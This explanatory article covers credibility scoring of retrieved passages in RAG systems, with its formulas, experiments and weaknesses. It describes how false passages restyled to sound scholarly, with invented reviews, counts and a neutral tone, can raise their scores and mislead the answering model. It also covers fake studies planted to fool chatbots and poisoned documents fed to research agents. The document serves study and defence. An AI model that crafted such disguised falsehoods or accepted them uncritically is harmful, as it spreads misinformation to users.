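# How false passages in an authoritative style fool the credibility classifiers of retrieval systems

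## What a passage credibility score is

A passage credibility score is a number that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be free of misinformation. Some systems that answer questions from documents compute one for every passage they find, then give doubtful passages less weight in the answer or remove them before generating it. The model that computes the score, called a credibility estimator, uses only the text of the passage. It therefore takes little compute to run, but it can score a false passage written like a journal article as highly as a true one.

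### Fetching, selecting and answering

On its own, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can use only the knowledge its parameters held when training ended, which doesn't include yesterday's news or a company's private files. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up passages in a document collection, and the language model answers from them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters lack in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*.

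The system answers a question in three steps. First, it fetches candidate passages from an index that software has already built by cutting up the documents. It matches the question to passages either by shared words (the standard formula is BM25) or by closeness of meaning. Next, a second model, the reranker, reorders the candidates more carefully and keeps the best few. Finally, the language model receives the question and the remaining passages and writes an answer, often with citations. The sample pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) fetches 200 candidates before reranking. In newer "agentic" systems, the language model chooses when to search and what to search for, but the steps are the same.

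Retrieval systems normally fetch and select passages by relevance. The common methods all find, as Tang and colleagues put it, "which units score highest against this query", and that score does not measure truth.

Suppose someone asks who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Wilhelm Röntgen, in 1901, for the discovery of X-rays. Albert Einstein received the prize for 1921, for his work on the photoelectric effect. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, a method for making RAG systems take account of credibility, use this question as their illustration, with a false document that names Einstein. Here is that falsehood in a plain version:

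> Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

And here it is in a scholarly version:

> A 1998 review of 412 documents in the archives of the Nobel Committee confirms that Albert Einstein received the inaugural Nobel Prize in Physics for his contributions to theoretical physics.

No such review exists. The date, the document count, the institution and the even tone are style cues, features of presentation that a writer can add without making the claim any truer. Both versions match the question about as well as a correct passage on Röntgen would, so relevance alone gives a search system no basis for excluding either.

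### What a false passage does to the answer

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) writes that RAG often rests on an implicit assumption that the retrieved text is reliable. To test what happens when it isn't, Yigit-Sert first asked two language models 100 factual questions without giving them any passages. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly. When it then received three false passages written in an encyclopedic tone, it got 56.8% of those 74 wrong. It also got 37.8% of them wrong when all three passages came from Wikipedia, found through a search that combined the question with its correct answer. Some of those passages were probably incomplete or irrelevant. The falsehoods therefore account for about 19 percentage points of the 56.8% error rate, and retrieval itself accounts for the rest.

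Deng and colleagues found a similar drop with a smaller amount of false text. They gave Llama3-8B, a small open model, four relevant Wikipedia passages for each question in Natural Questions, a standard question set, and its answers matched the reference answer exactly 33.1% of the time. Adding one false, news-style document cut this to 16.0%. The model scored 20.6% with no documents at all, so one false passage among five more than cancelled the benefit of the other four. The team put the false document directly in the prompt, so the test measured the harm such a passage does once it is retrieved, but not how often that would happen.

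Searches of the open web do retrieve false passages. In 2021 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations, ran a health track over more than a billion web pages. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and Smucker compared each system's ranking with two ideal orderings, one of helpful documents and one of harmful ones. The ranking from a plain BM25 search agreed slightly more with the harmful ordering (0.144) than with the helpful one (0.122).

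### The definition, and what it leaves open

Deng and colleagues define a document's credibility as the probability that it contains no misinformation. In their illustration, the Röntgen document has a score of 0.8 and the Einstein document 0.1. Misinformation here means false or misleading information regardless of intent, so it includes honest mistakes. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same broad definition in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*.

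Taken literally, the definition gives a passage with nine true sentences and one false one a score near 0, because the passage contains misinformation. Longer passages also score lower when each sentence is equally reliable. If each of ten sentences had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Estimators do not usually make this sentence-by-sentence calculation. Some are classifiers trained on labelled text, and others are general language models prompted for a rating. *ReliableRAG* (2026), for instance, has a language model rate authenticity from 0 to 10, then uses a threshold to sort passages into high and low credibility. A rating of 8 out of 10 can be read as a probability of 0.8 only if testing shows that about 80% of passages with that rating are free of misinformation.

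Credibility is defined even more loosely outside RAG. In *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) find no single accepted definition. In much of the work they review, a credibility score combines separate signals such as bias, persuasion techniques and factuality, and content can lack credibility without being false. An estimator built on that literature may measure something other than the probability Deng and colleagues mean.

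### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A publisher's reliability depends on its track record rather than on whether a particular claim is true, so one can score it without reading the page. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of credibility scores for web domains, gives half the weight to the site's category (such as fake, conspiracy, satire or reliable) and smaller weights to signals such as the number of fact-checked claims, traffic rank and the age of the domain. Every article on a site gets the same score, so a misprint in a good newspaper scores higher than a correct date on a conspiracy site.

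Relevance is a relation between a passage and a question, so a false passage can be relevant. Under the TREC (2021) judging instructions for the health track, a document counts as useful even if the person judging it believes it is wrong or harmful, because searchers often do not recognise misinformation.

How authoritative a text sounds depends as much on readers as on the text. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how susceptible language models are to misinformation, GPT-4o-mini rates how believable a claim would feel to an average person online. The study states that this rating does not measure factual accuracy, though few credibility scores are labeled so clearly.

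For the two Nobel passages the four properties come out as follows.

| Property | Plain version | Scholarly version |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the question | Yes | Yes |
| True | No | No |
| From a reliable publisher | Text does not show it | Text does not show it |
| Sounds authoritative | No | Yes |

A score that tracked truth would be low for both versions of the false claim. If anything, the scholarly version should score lower, because it adds a fictitious review. When it scores higher, the difference comes from presentation.

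Human judges can also rate a false document as credible. The TREC health track labeled usefulness, correctness and credibility separately, and it ranked documents that were useful, incorrect and of excellent credibility as the most harmful. Judges assessing credibility were told to look for a known publisher, the author's qualifications, references and good writing, and not to follow links or research the document's claims. An incorrect document could therefore look credible, since anyone can add a reference list or claim qualifications. Content did play a part, because judges were also told to mark down claims that contradicted well-known medical consensus.

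### How a classifier learns, and what a shortcut is

A trained classifier learns from passages already labelled "credible" or "not credible". Training software runs each passage through the model, compares the output with the label and adjusts the model's parameters to bring the two closer. After many thousands of adjustments, the parameters amount to a decision rule that nobody wrote down. Developers judge this rule mainly by holding back a random part of the labelled data as a test set and counting how many of those passages the classifier gets right.

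If the credible examples all came from medical journals and the others from a forum for miracle cures, a rule that checked the medical claims would separate the two groups, and so would a rule that looked for a reference list. Both rules would do well on the held-back passages, which come from the same journals and forum, so the test results would not show which rule the classifier had learned. The reference list is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make a text true or false.

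*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of this problem. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by position. It does well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when position no longer matches shape. In a less artificial example, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. A credibility classifier could similarly rely on a publisher's house style if its training labels depend on who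 published a text.

Deliberately breaking the link fixes the test. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Truth over Tricks* for misinformation detectors, which judge rumours and news and are not part of RAG systems. They trained a classifier built on DeBERTa, a pretrained text model, on data in which emotional tone correlated with the label, then tested it on data in which the correlation was reversed. On Pheme, a rumour dataset, accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on a random sample of the same size. They ran similar tests for writing style, topic and how predictable the wording is. The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets, and in a few cases accuracy rose.

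### Calibration error

Accuracy measures how often an estimator's verdicts are right. A score also shows how sure the estimator is, and calibration measures how closely that confidence matches the facts. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses weather forecasts as an example. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them.

When scores range from 0 to 1, a passage that scores above 0.5 can be treated as "credible". The confidence in that verdict is the score itself, or 1 minus the score if the verdict is "not credible". If a false passage scores 0.9, the classifier has wrongly labeled it credible with 90% confidence.

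The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts *n* verdicts into *M* bins by confidence. For each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say an estimator scores ten passages. On five of them its confidence is 0.9 and three of the five verdicts are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. On the other five its confidence is 0.6 and three verdicts are again right, so the gap is 0. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

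A low calibration error does not guarantee that an estimator is useful. Pavlovic points out that a model can reach zero error by always predicting the most common class, with that class's frequency as its confidence. In a collection where 70% of passages are true, an estimator that scored everything 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish true passages from false ones. The measured error also depends on the number of bins. And it is an average over the text tested, so a small error on ordinary articles does not imply a small error on articles in an unfamiliar style.

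Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, measure calibration error in general language models that judge whether news is real or fake. With ten bins, LLaMA-3-8B has a calibration error of only 0.016 on the original articles of one dataset, LUN, at an accuracy of 86.9%. They track confidence as well as accuracy because a wrong verdict prompts a human to look again only when its confidence is low. This reason also applies to retrieval, since a wrong verdict with high confidence lets a false passage straight through in a RAG system with a cut-off score.

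### Disguise and accident

Someone may deliberately give a false passage an authoritative style. Wei and colleagues describe a family of attacks called content camouflage, in which a rewrite keeps the deceptive meaning but changes the style, sentiment or credibility cues. Rewriting the plain Nobel passage as the scholarly one to get it past an estimator would be such an attack.

A false passage can also be well written and well formatted without any intent to fool a classifier. A careful author may repeat an error from an older book, or a language model may produce a fluent paragraph with the wrong name in it. A text-only estimator gives identical passages the same score because its input doesn't include intent. The threat differs, however, because only an attacker tries several versions and keeps the one that scores best.

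One real case falls between the two. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The team meant to trick language models but left obvious signs that the studies were fake. The listed funders were the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*. Several popular chatbots still presented the condition as real, as Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* recounts. The scientific format may have helped, but so may the lack of any other text about a newly invented word, and we can't separate the two effects from this case.

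Controlled experiments can measure the effect of disguise. Researchers score the same claims before and after restyling, which means rewriting a passage in another style without changing its claims, and record how far the score moves. Measuring the risk from false passages that happen to sound authoritative needs a different test, in which researchers collect false passages, leave them unedited, and count how many score above the threshold.

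## How the score is produced and how it changes the answer

Most text-only credibility estimators are either trained classifiers or prompted scorers, which are general language models instructed to rate a passage. Srba and colleagues distinguish detection methods that analyse style from those that compare content with reliable knowledge, and they accept a language model as a source of that knowledge. Trained classifiers mainly analyse style. A prompted scorer can compare a passage with information learned in training, but it cannot look anything up.

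### The trained classifier

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) built a typical classifier, though for news rather than for RAG. Its input is an article's title and body, joined and cut to the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 400 words. Text after that point doesn't affect the score.

The tokens go into an encoder, in this case RoBERTa, a network that learned general patterns of English by filling in hidden words in a large body of text. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. One extra vector, at a marker in front of the first word, stands for the whole text. With two classes, the last step usually takes this form:

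$$p(\text{credible}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the vector for the whole text, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. A weighted sum of 2 in the exponent gives a probability of 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training also adjusts the encoder.

A new passage scores high when its vector lies on the same side of the decision boundary as those of the training articles labelled credible. The calculation doesn't compare the passage's claims with any source, so what the score measures depends on how the training articles got their labels.

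### Labels borrowed from publishers

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts misinformation datasets by whether experts labelled single claims, whole articles or publishers. Claim labels are the most precise but take the most work. Publisher labels take the least, because rating a website in effect labels every article on it. Some datasets mix these levels, for example by checking false articles one by one but labelling other articles credible because they come from reputable publishers.

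Zhou and colleagues trained on source-level labels, which an article inherits from its publisher. They took the labels from the ratings that the website Media Bias/Fact Check gives to news outlets. One article in their data reports that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and closely resembled what the BBC published that day, but it was labeled "unreliable" because it appeared in the Daily Mail.

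Labelling each article with its site's rating penalises fact-checking. Suppose that 80% of the articles on a badly rated site are accurate. A classifier that checked every claim perfectly would call those articles credible, and training would count each of those answers as an error. A classifier that recognised the site from its house style and gave all its articles the same low score would make no errors. Training therefore teaches the classifier to recognise the writing styles of good and bad publishers.

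Zhou and colleagues divided the articles at random into training and test sets, so that the same publishers appeared in both, and RoBERTa reached 96.9% accuracy. They then shuffled the ratings among the publishers, so that each publisher still had one label for all its articles but the label was unrelated to reliability. RoBERTa trained on the shuffled ratings reached 95.0%. The network can evidently recognise publishers and memorise an arbitrary label for each, and this ability alone would account for nearly all of the 96.9%. The network trained on the real ratings may also have learned something else.

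On publishers absent from the training data, average accuracy fell to 80.4% over five runs, with the best run above 90% and the worst below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on these new sites depended partly on how closely they resembled training sites with the same label. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues used the network's own vectors to divide each new site's distance from the nearest training site with the opposite label by its distance from the nearest one with the same label. The ratio averaged 11.6 for the ten sites with the highest accuracy and 5.8 for the ten with the lowest. A false passage written like a reputable newspaper would resemble credible training articles in the same way, although the team did not test one.

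More varied training data may help. Verhoeven and colleagues built a large news dataset covering many publishers and report initial evidence that its size and diversity help classifiers generalise. The classifier they trained still had particular difficulty with unfamiliar classes of publisher, and it did worse on publishers with few articles.

### The prompted scorer

A prompted scorer needs no labels. Deng and colleagues used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to score passages for CrAM. The prompt tells the model to judge a text's authenticity from its internal knowledge and give a score from 0 to 10, then provides two worked examples and the passage to be scored. One example is a passage claiming that newly uncovered documents show Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, followed by a point-by-point analysis and a score of 0. The other is an accurate passage on Röntgen, which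 gets a 10. The model writes an analysis and then a score, and the software keeps only the score.

The instruction is thus about facts, and in one of its examples a claimed archival find does not raise the score. For a well-known fact such as the first Nobel Prize, the model's memory can outweigh the style of the passage. But people use RAG largely for information the model lacks, and then the score can depend on little besides how consistent, plausible and well presented the text is. The score can also vary between runs because Deng and colleagues set GPT-3.5 to sample its wording at random, so a passage that gets a 7 once may get an 8 the next time.

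Deng and colleagues measured how well the ratings separate true from false passages by computing the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true passage scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect scoring 1. GPT-3.5 reached 0.801, so it misordered about one pair in five.

*ReliableRAG* reports 0.86 for another model, GLM-4-Flash, on the paper's own set of passages. Most Wikipedia passages scored near the top of the scale. The scores of the false passages, which GLM-4-Flash had also written, were spread out, and some were as high as Wikipedia's.

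### Removing or labelling passages

The simplest way to use a score is exclusion, which removes every passage below a threshold. If two true passages score 8 and 7 and a false one scores 3, a threshold of 5 removes only the false one. But exclusion also removes any true passage that mistakenly scores below the threshold, along with any fact that only it contained.

For this reason, *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the passages and puts a credibility label (high, medium or low) in front of each, a method it calls credibility-aware generation. Most language models used the labels poorly at first. On a set of news questions where three quarters of the passages were fake, Llama-2-7B answered 17.9% correctly without labels and 21.3% with them. GPT-3.5 improved more, from 23.1% to 40.8%.

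Pan and colleagues therefore trained models to follow the labels. They took about 15,000 examples from existing datasets, labelled the passages, and had GPT-3.5 explain each known correct answer with reference to the labels. After training on these explanations, Llama-2-7B answered 44.2% of the news questions correctly and Mistral-7B answered 61.3%.

The team considers a language model's own knowledge an unreliable basis for judging credibility, so the labels come from outside the text. In their benchmark, a passage starts with a relevance level *R* from 1 to 3. It loses a level each time its age *T* passes another multiple of a time limit *τ*, though it never falls below 1. The final label is the lower of this result and the reliability level *S* of the source:

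$$\text{Cred} = \min\bigl(\max(R - \lfloor T/\tau \rfloor,\ 1),\ S\bigr)$$

In the news test, the researchers gave every fake passage the lowest source level because they knew they had generated it, so its style could not raise the label. If a developer instead takes the labels from an estimator that reads the text, an authoritative style can raise a fake passage's label, and a model trained to rely on labels will then give that passage more weight.

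When Pan and colleagues replaced the relevance-based labels with perfect ones, which marked exactly the text that supported the answer, their trained Llama-2-7B gained an average of 14.4 percentage points across three question sets. Using a finer scale, from 0 to 9 instead of three levels, did not help much, and models without the special training did worse with it in 12 of 16 comparisons.

Keeping low-rated passages also seems better than discarding them, at least for a model trained on labels. A Llama-2-7B trained on similar data without labels, with the low-credibility passages removed, answered 40.8% of the news questions correctly. The version given all the passages and their labels answered 44.2% correctly. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, the figures were 35.4% and 57.8%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of keeping the passages, because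 only the label-trained version was also trained on written explanations.

### Scaling attention

CrAM, a method by Deng and colleagues, applies the scores inside the language model and needs no retraining. When a model processes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. The more weight a token gets, the more it contributes to what the model computes next. CrAM reduces the weight on tokens from passages with low scores.

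It first rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, a step known as min-max normalisation. For a token *j*, with *S* now standing for the set of all the passages' scores, the rescaled score is

$$\bar{s}_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)} & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to passage } i \\[6pt] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second case covers the question and the instructions, which keep their full weight. CrAM then changes the attention weights of a head *h*:

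$$(A_h)^*_k = \text{Norm}\bigl((A_h)_k \odot \bar{s}\bigr)$$

The row $(A_h)_k$ contains the weights that the head uses when it processes token *k*. The operator ⊙ multiplies each weight by the rescaled score of its token, and Norm divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

CrAM makes this change only in the attention heads through which false passages most influence the answer. To find them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with one false passage among the true ones, and recorded the probability $P_0$ that the model would give the wrong answer. They then set the false passage's weight to 0 in a single head and recorded the new probability $P_1$. The difference $P_0 - P_1$, averaged over the questions, is that head's contribution. They used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to change. With ideal scores, Llama3-8B answered 36.9% of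 Natural Questions correctly when CrAM changed only the selected heads, but only 22.4% when it changed all 1,024.

### What one gamed score does

In the earlier example, the three passages score 8, 7 and 3. The lowest score is 3 and the range is 5, so the weights are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the false passage drops out of the selected heads. If someone restyles the false passage and its score rises to 9, the lowest score becomes 7 and the range becomes 2.

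| Passage | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True passage A | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| True passage B | 7 | 0.8 | 7 | 0 |
| False passage | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The true passages and their scores are unchanged, but one gamed score has halved passage A's weight and reduced passage B's to zero, so B no longer affects the answer.

The effect on attention is larger than it looks from the weights. If a selected head would normally give 30% of its attention to each passage and 10% to the question, CrAM with the original scores changes the passages' shares to 47%, 38% and 0%. After the restyling, they are 27%, 0% and 55%. The false passage now gets nearly twice the attention it would have had with no defence. The other heads still attend to all three passages, so passage B keeps some influence on the answer.

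The false passage could push passage B's weight to 0 without getting the top score. At 7.5 it would get a weight of 0.5, and B would still fall to 0 because the lowest-scoring passage gets no weight. Under exclusion with a threshold of 5, the restyled passage would also get through, but both true passages would stay in the prompt at full strength. The same holds for scores written into the prompt. CrAM does more damage because its normalisation makes each passage's weight depend on the scores of the others.

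The formula can also fail without an attacker. If three true passages score 9, 8 and 7, the third gets a weight of 0 in the selected heads. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero, so an implementation has to handle that case separately.

### What estimator error costs

Deng and colleagues tested CrAM with ideal scores (10 for every true passage and 1 for every false one) and with GPT-3.5's ratings. Everything else stayed the same, so the gap between the two results measures how much errors in GPT-3.5's ratings reduced accuracy. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference on two standard question sets.

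| Question set and model | Four true passages | One false passage added, no defence | Exclusion, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM, ideal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen1.5-7B | 27.6 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 29.1 |
| Natural Questions, Llama2-13B | 28.9 | 11.9 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 33.6 |
| Natural Questions, Llama3-8B | 33.1 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 36.9 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 52.9 |
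| TriviaQA, Llama2-13B | 62.5 | 28.0 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 64.3 | 36.8 | 57.7 | 62.2 | 64.4 |

Even with imperfect scores, CrAM recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false passage. Errors in the scores lowered accuracy by 6.0 to 8.5 points on Natural Questions but only 0.8 to 3.7 on TriviaQA. Perhaps GPT-3.5 had learned more of the facts needed for TriviaQA than for Natural Questions. The answering models had. Llama3-8B, for example, answered 55.7% of TriviaQA correctly without any passages, compared with 20.6% of Natural Questions.

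These losses in accuracy come from ordinary mistakes on passages that nobody had restyled to raise their scores. If restyling reliably gave the false passage the top score, CrAM would give it full weight, and accuracy could fall below the figures in the no-defence column. Deng and colleagues did not test that case.

CrAM's lead over simpler methods is also uncertain. *ReliableRAG* tested it on questions that need facts from several passages, using three answering models and three question sets. Replacing ideal scores with GLM-4-Flash's ratings lowered CrAM's results by 0.8 to 17.4 points. Exclusion beat CrAM in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. However, *ReliableRAG* added exclusion to a method that already writes the scores into the prompt, and in six of the nine cases the results with and without exclusion were identical to the second decimal. The threshold probably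 removed very few passages, so the advantage over CrAM came mostly from the scores in the prompt. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that putting scores in the prompt worked less well than either exclusion or CrAM. This difference may be because CrAM's normalisation does more harm on questions with several steps, where giving a single true passage the lowest score can prevent the model from reaching the answer.

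All the models in Deng and colleagues' experiments date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, and the answering models were small for their time. A current model would know more facts and should make a better scorer. *ReliableRAG* gives some evidence for this. In its own pipeline, which scores extracted facts instead of whole passages, replacing GLM-4-Flash with the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B raised accuracy on one question set from 34.4% to 41.3%. This result does not show whether a better scorer is harder to fool with an authoritative style.

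### How the test passages were made

In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the true passages came from Wikipedia and GPT-3.5 wrote the false ones as short news items, so truth and style varied together. A scorer that rated encyclopedic prose above news prose would have separated the two groups by style alone. The AUC of 0.801 therefore does not show how much of the separation came from factual knowledge. Testing true news items and false encyclopedia entries as well would have shown this.

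Many of the false passages also named the correct answer in order to deny it, for example by saying that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the prize, which more carefully written ones would not do. Deng and colleagues suspected that these mentions of the correct answer were why CrAM with a false passage sometimes did better than ordinary RAG with only true ones. When they blanked out the correct answers in the false passages, Llama3-8B's result on Natural Questions fell from 36.9% to 33.8%, close to the 33.1% it reached with four true passages.

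A limited literature search found no study that tests a RAG credibility estimator on falsehoods deliberately written in a scholarly style. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how hard generated misinformation is to verify, contains suitable test material, including invented entries in an encyclopedic tone and existing articles with one fact changed. A scorer that relied on style would give an altered article the same score as the original.

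Yigit-Sert's false passages had an academic tone, but the experiment had no separate credibility scorer. Instead, the prompt instructed the answering model to choose the most reliable information when passages conflicted. When one of the three passages was false, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 41.9% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided, about four percentage points more than with Wikipedia passages alone.

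The closest evidence on scholarly style comes from *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested research agents that search repeatedly and then write a long report. For each of 100 tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and generated documents supporting it, written as research papers, blog posts, news articles or social media posts. They added these to the agents' search results and counted how many reports adopted the conclusion. They averaged the results across two open-source agents, each running on three recent models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

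| Style of the false documents | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Research paper | 61.0% |
| Blog post | 53.0% |
| News article | 44.0% |
| Social media post | 37.5% |

The versions written as papers led to the false conclusions most often in all six combinations of agent and model. The same was true of Google's Gemini Deep Research, where the rate was 54% for papers and 28% for social media posts. Without the false documents, none of the open-source agents' reports reached the false conclusions. The team generated each version separately, so the versions may differ in detail and length as well as in style.

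Five models, including the three used in the agents, checked the documents beforehand. They could search the web, and when asked directly whether a document was misleading, all five flagged every document in the final set. Yet the three agent models adopted many of the false conclusions when they encountered the documents during a research task. A text-only credibility estimator is asked directly, as the checkers were, but it can't search the web before answering.

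## Which text features credibility classifiers rely on

Srba and colleagues divide credibility signals into content-based ones, which come from the text, and context-based ones, such as the reputation of a web domain or the number of shares. A text-only estimator has no access to the context-based signals.

### Candidate features

The scholarly Nobel passage differs from the plain one in several ways at once, and a classifier could be responding to any of them.

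| Feature | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Tone | A separate classifier labels the text subjective or neutral |
| Sentiment | A separate classifier labels the text positive, negative or neutral |
| Vocabulary | How common the words are, or how long |
| Topic | A separate classifier assigns a subject, such as politics or sport |
| Fluency | Perplexity under a language model |
| References | Number of citations, links or quotations |
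| Figures | Number of dates, counts and percentages |

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Smooth, conventional prose has a low perplexity, while typing errors and unusual names raise it. A false sentence can be highly predictable and a true one surprising.

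None of these features makes a claim true, though some may help indicate whether it is true in a particular setting. Srba and colleagues describe an analysis by Grieve and Woodfield of Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who invented stories. Blair's false articles contained less information for their length than his genuine ones and sounded less confident, perhaps because he had no facts to build on. The analysis covers only one reporter, and a writer who invents figures as well as events can supply the missing information.

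### A toy model

The following model is an illustration with made-up weights. It gives a passage one point each for references (*r*), statistics (*s*) and neutral tone (*n*), and has no input for whether the claim is true:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(-1.5 + 1.2\,r + 0.8\,s + 1.0\,n), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is the formula from the last step of a trained classifier. The scholarly Nobel passage cites a review, gives a count of 412 documents and has the even tone of a report, so it gets all three points, while the plain version gets none.

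| Passage | References | Statistics | Neutral tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Scholarly, without the review | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Scholarly, without the even tone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Scholarly, without the document count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Scholarly version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |

Arguably, a single bare sentence is neutral too, in which case the plain version would score 0.38, still below a threshold of 0.5. A plain sentence correctly saying that Röntgen won the prize would get the same score as the plain falsehood, so this model would discard the true sentence and keep the scholarly falsehood. Any two of the three cues are enough to put a passage above the threshold.

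### Testing whether a model uses a feature

The toy model's weights show which features it relies on. A network such as RoBERTa spreads what it has learned over more than a hundred million parameters, and no single parameter represents references or tone, so researchers have to infer from the network's behaviour which features it uses.

Ablation removes one feature and measures what changes. A researcher can delete the reference from a passage and score it again, as in the second row of the table, or remove the feature from the training data and retrain the classifier. The original classifier may have relied on the feature even if the change is small. If references and statistics nearly always occur together in the training data, a classifier retrained without references can use statistics instead and lose almost no accuracy.

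Researchers can also create a correlation between a feature and the label in the training data, then change it after training, as Wan and colleagues did with emotional tone. A large fall in accuracy means that the classifier learned the feature. Because the correlation is artificial, this test doesn't measure how much a classifier trained on ordinary data would use the same feature.

A style swap compares a classifier's scores for a passage before and after restyling. Restyling usually changes tone, vocabulary, length and fluency together, and may also drop facts, so the comparison doesn't show which feature caused a change in score.

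### What stylometry found

The first attempts to detect fake news from its wording came from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, long used to identify a text's author. The idea that style might also reveal a lie goes back to forensic psychology. In 1967 Udo Undeutsch proposed that accounts of experienced events differ in content and quality from accounts of imagined ones.

Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, tested a classifier on 1,627 articles from nine publishers, three mainstream, three strongly left-wing and three strongly right-wing. Journalists at BuzzFeed had checked the articles claim by claim shortly before the 2016 US election. The classifier used short sequences of letters, function words and parts of speech, ten readability formulas, the share of quoted words, external links and paragraph length.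 The team kept the test publishers out of the training data so that the classifier could not score well by recognising a publisher's house style.

The classifier separated partisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged articles that belong to the class) with recall (the share of articles in the class that the classifier flags). The classifier could not separate false articles from true ones. Within the partisan publishers, its best F1 for false or partly false articles was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 it would have scored by calling every article false.

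Style therefore revealed the type of publisher an article came from. Publisher type is easily mistaken for truth in this collection because 97% of the false or partly false articles came from partisan publishers. A rule that rejected everything written in a partisan style could catch nearly all of them, but would also reject most of the 458 partisan articles that the journalists had rated mostly true.

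The team also used unmasking, a form of repeated ablation. A simple classifier learns to separate two groups of articles by their most frequent words. The software then removes the words that separate the groups best, retrains the classifier and repeats. If accuracy collapses quickly, only a few words distinguished the groups, so their styles are similar. By this measure, left-wing and right-wing partisan articles were closer in style to each other than either was to mainstream articles.

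False text written by a language model may contain no trace of lying. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had Grover, a language model trained on news, answer questions about CNN articles in a sentence, and marked each answer true or false. Grover also has a version that detects machine-written articles. This detector could identify machine-written sentences with high accuracy. But even after training on these marked examples, it told articles with a false answer from those with a true one only 71% of the time.

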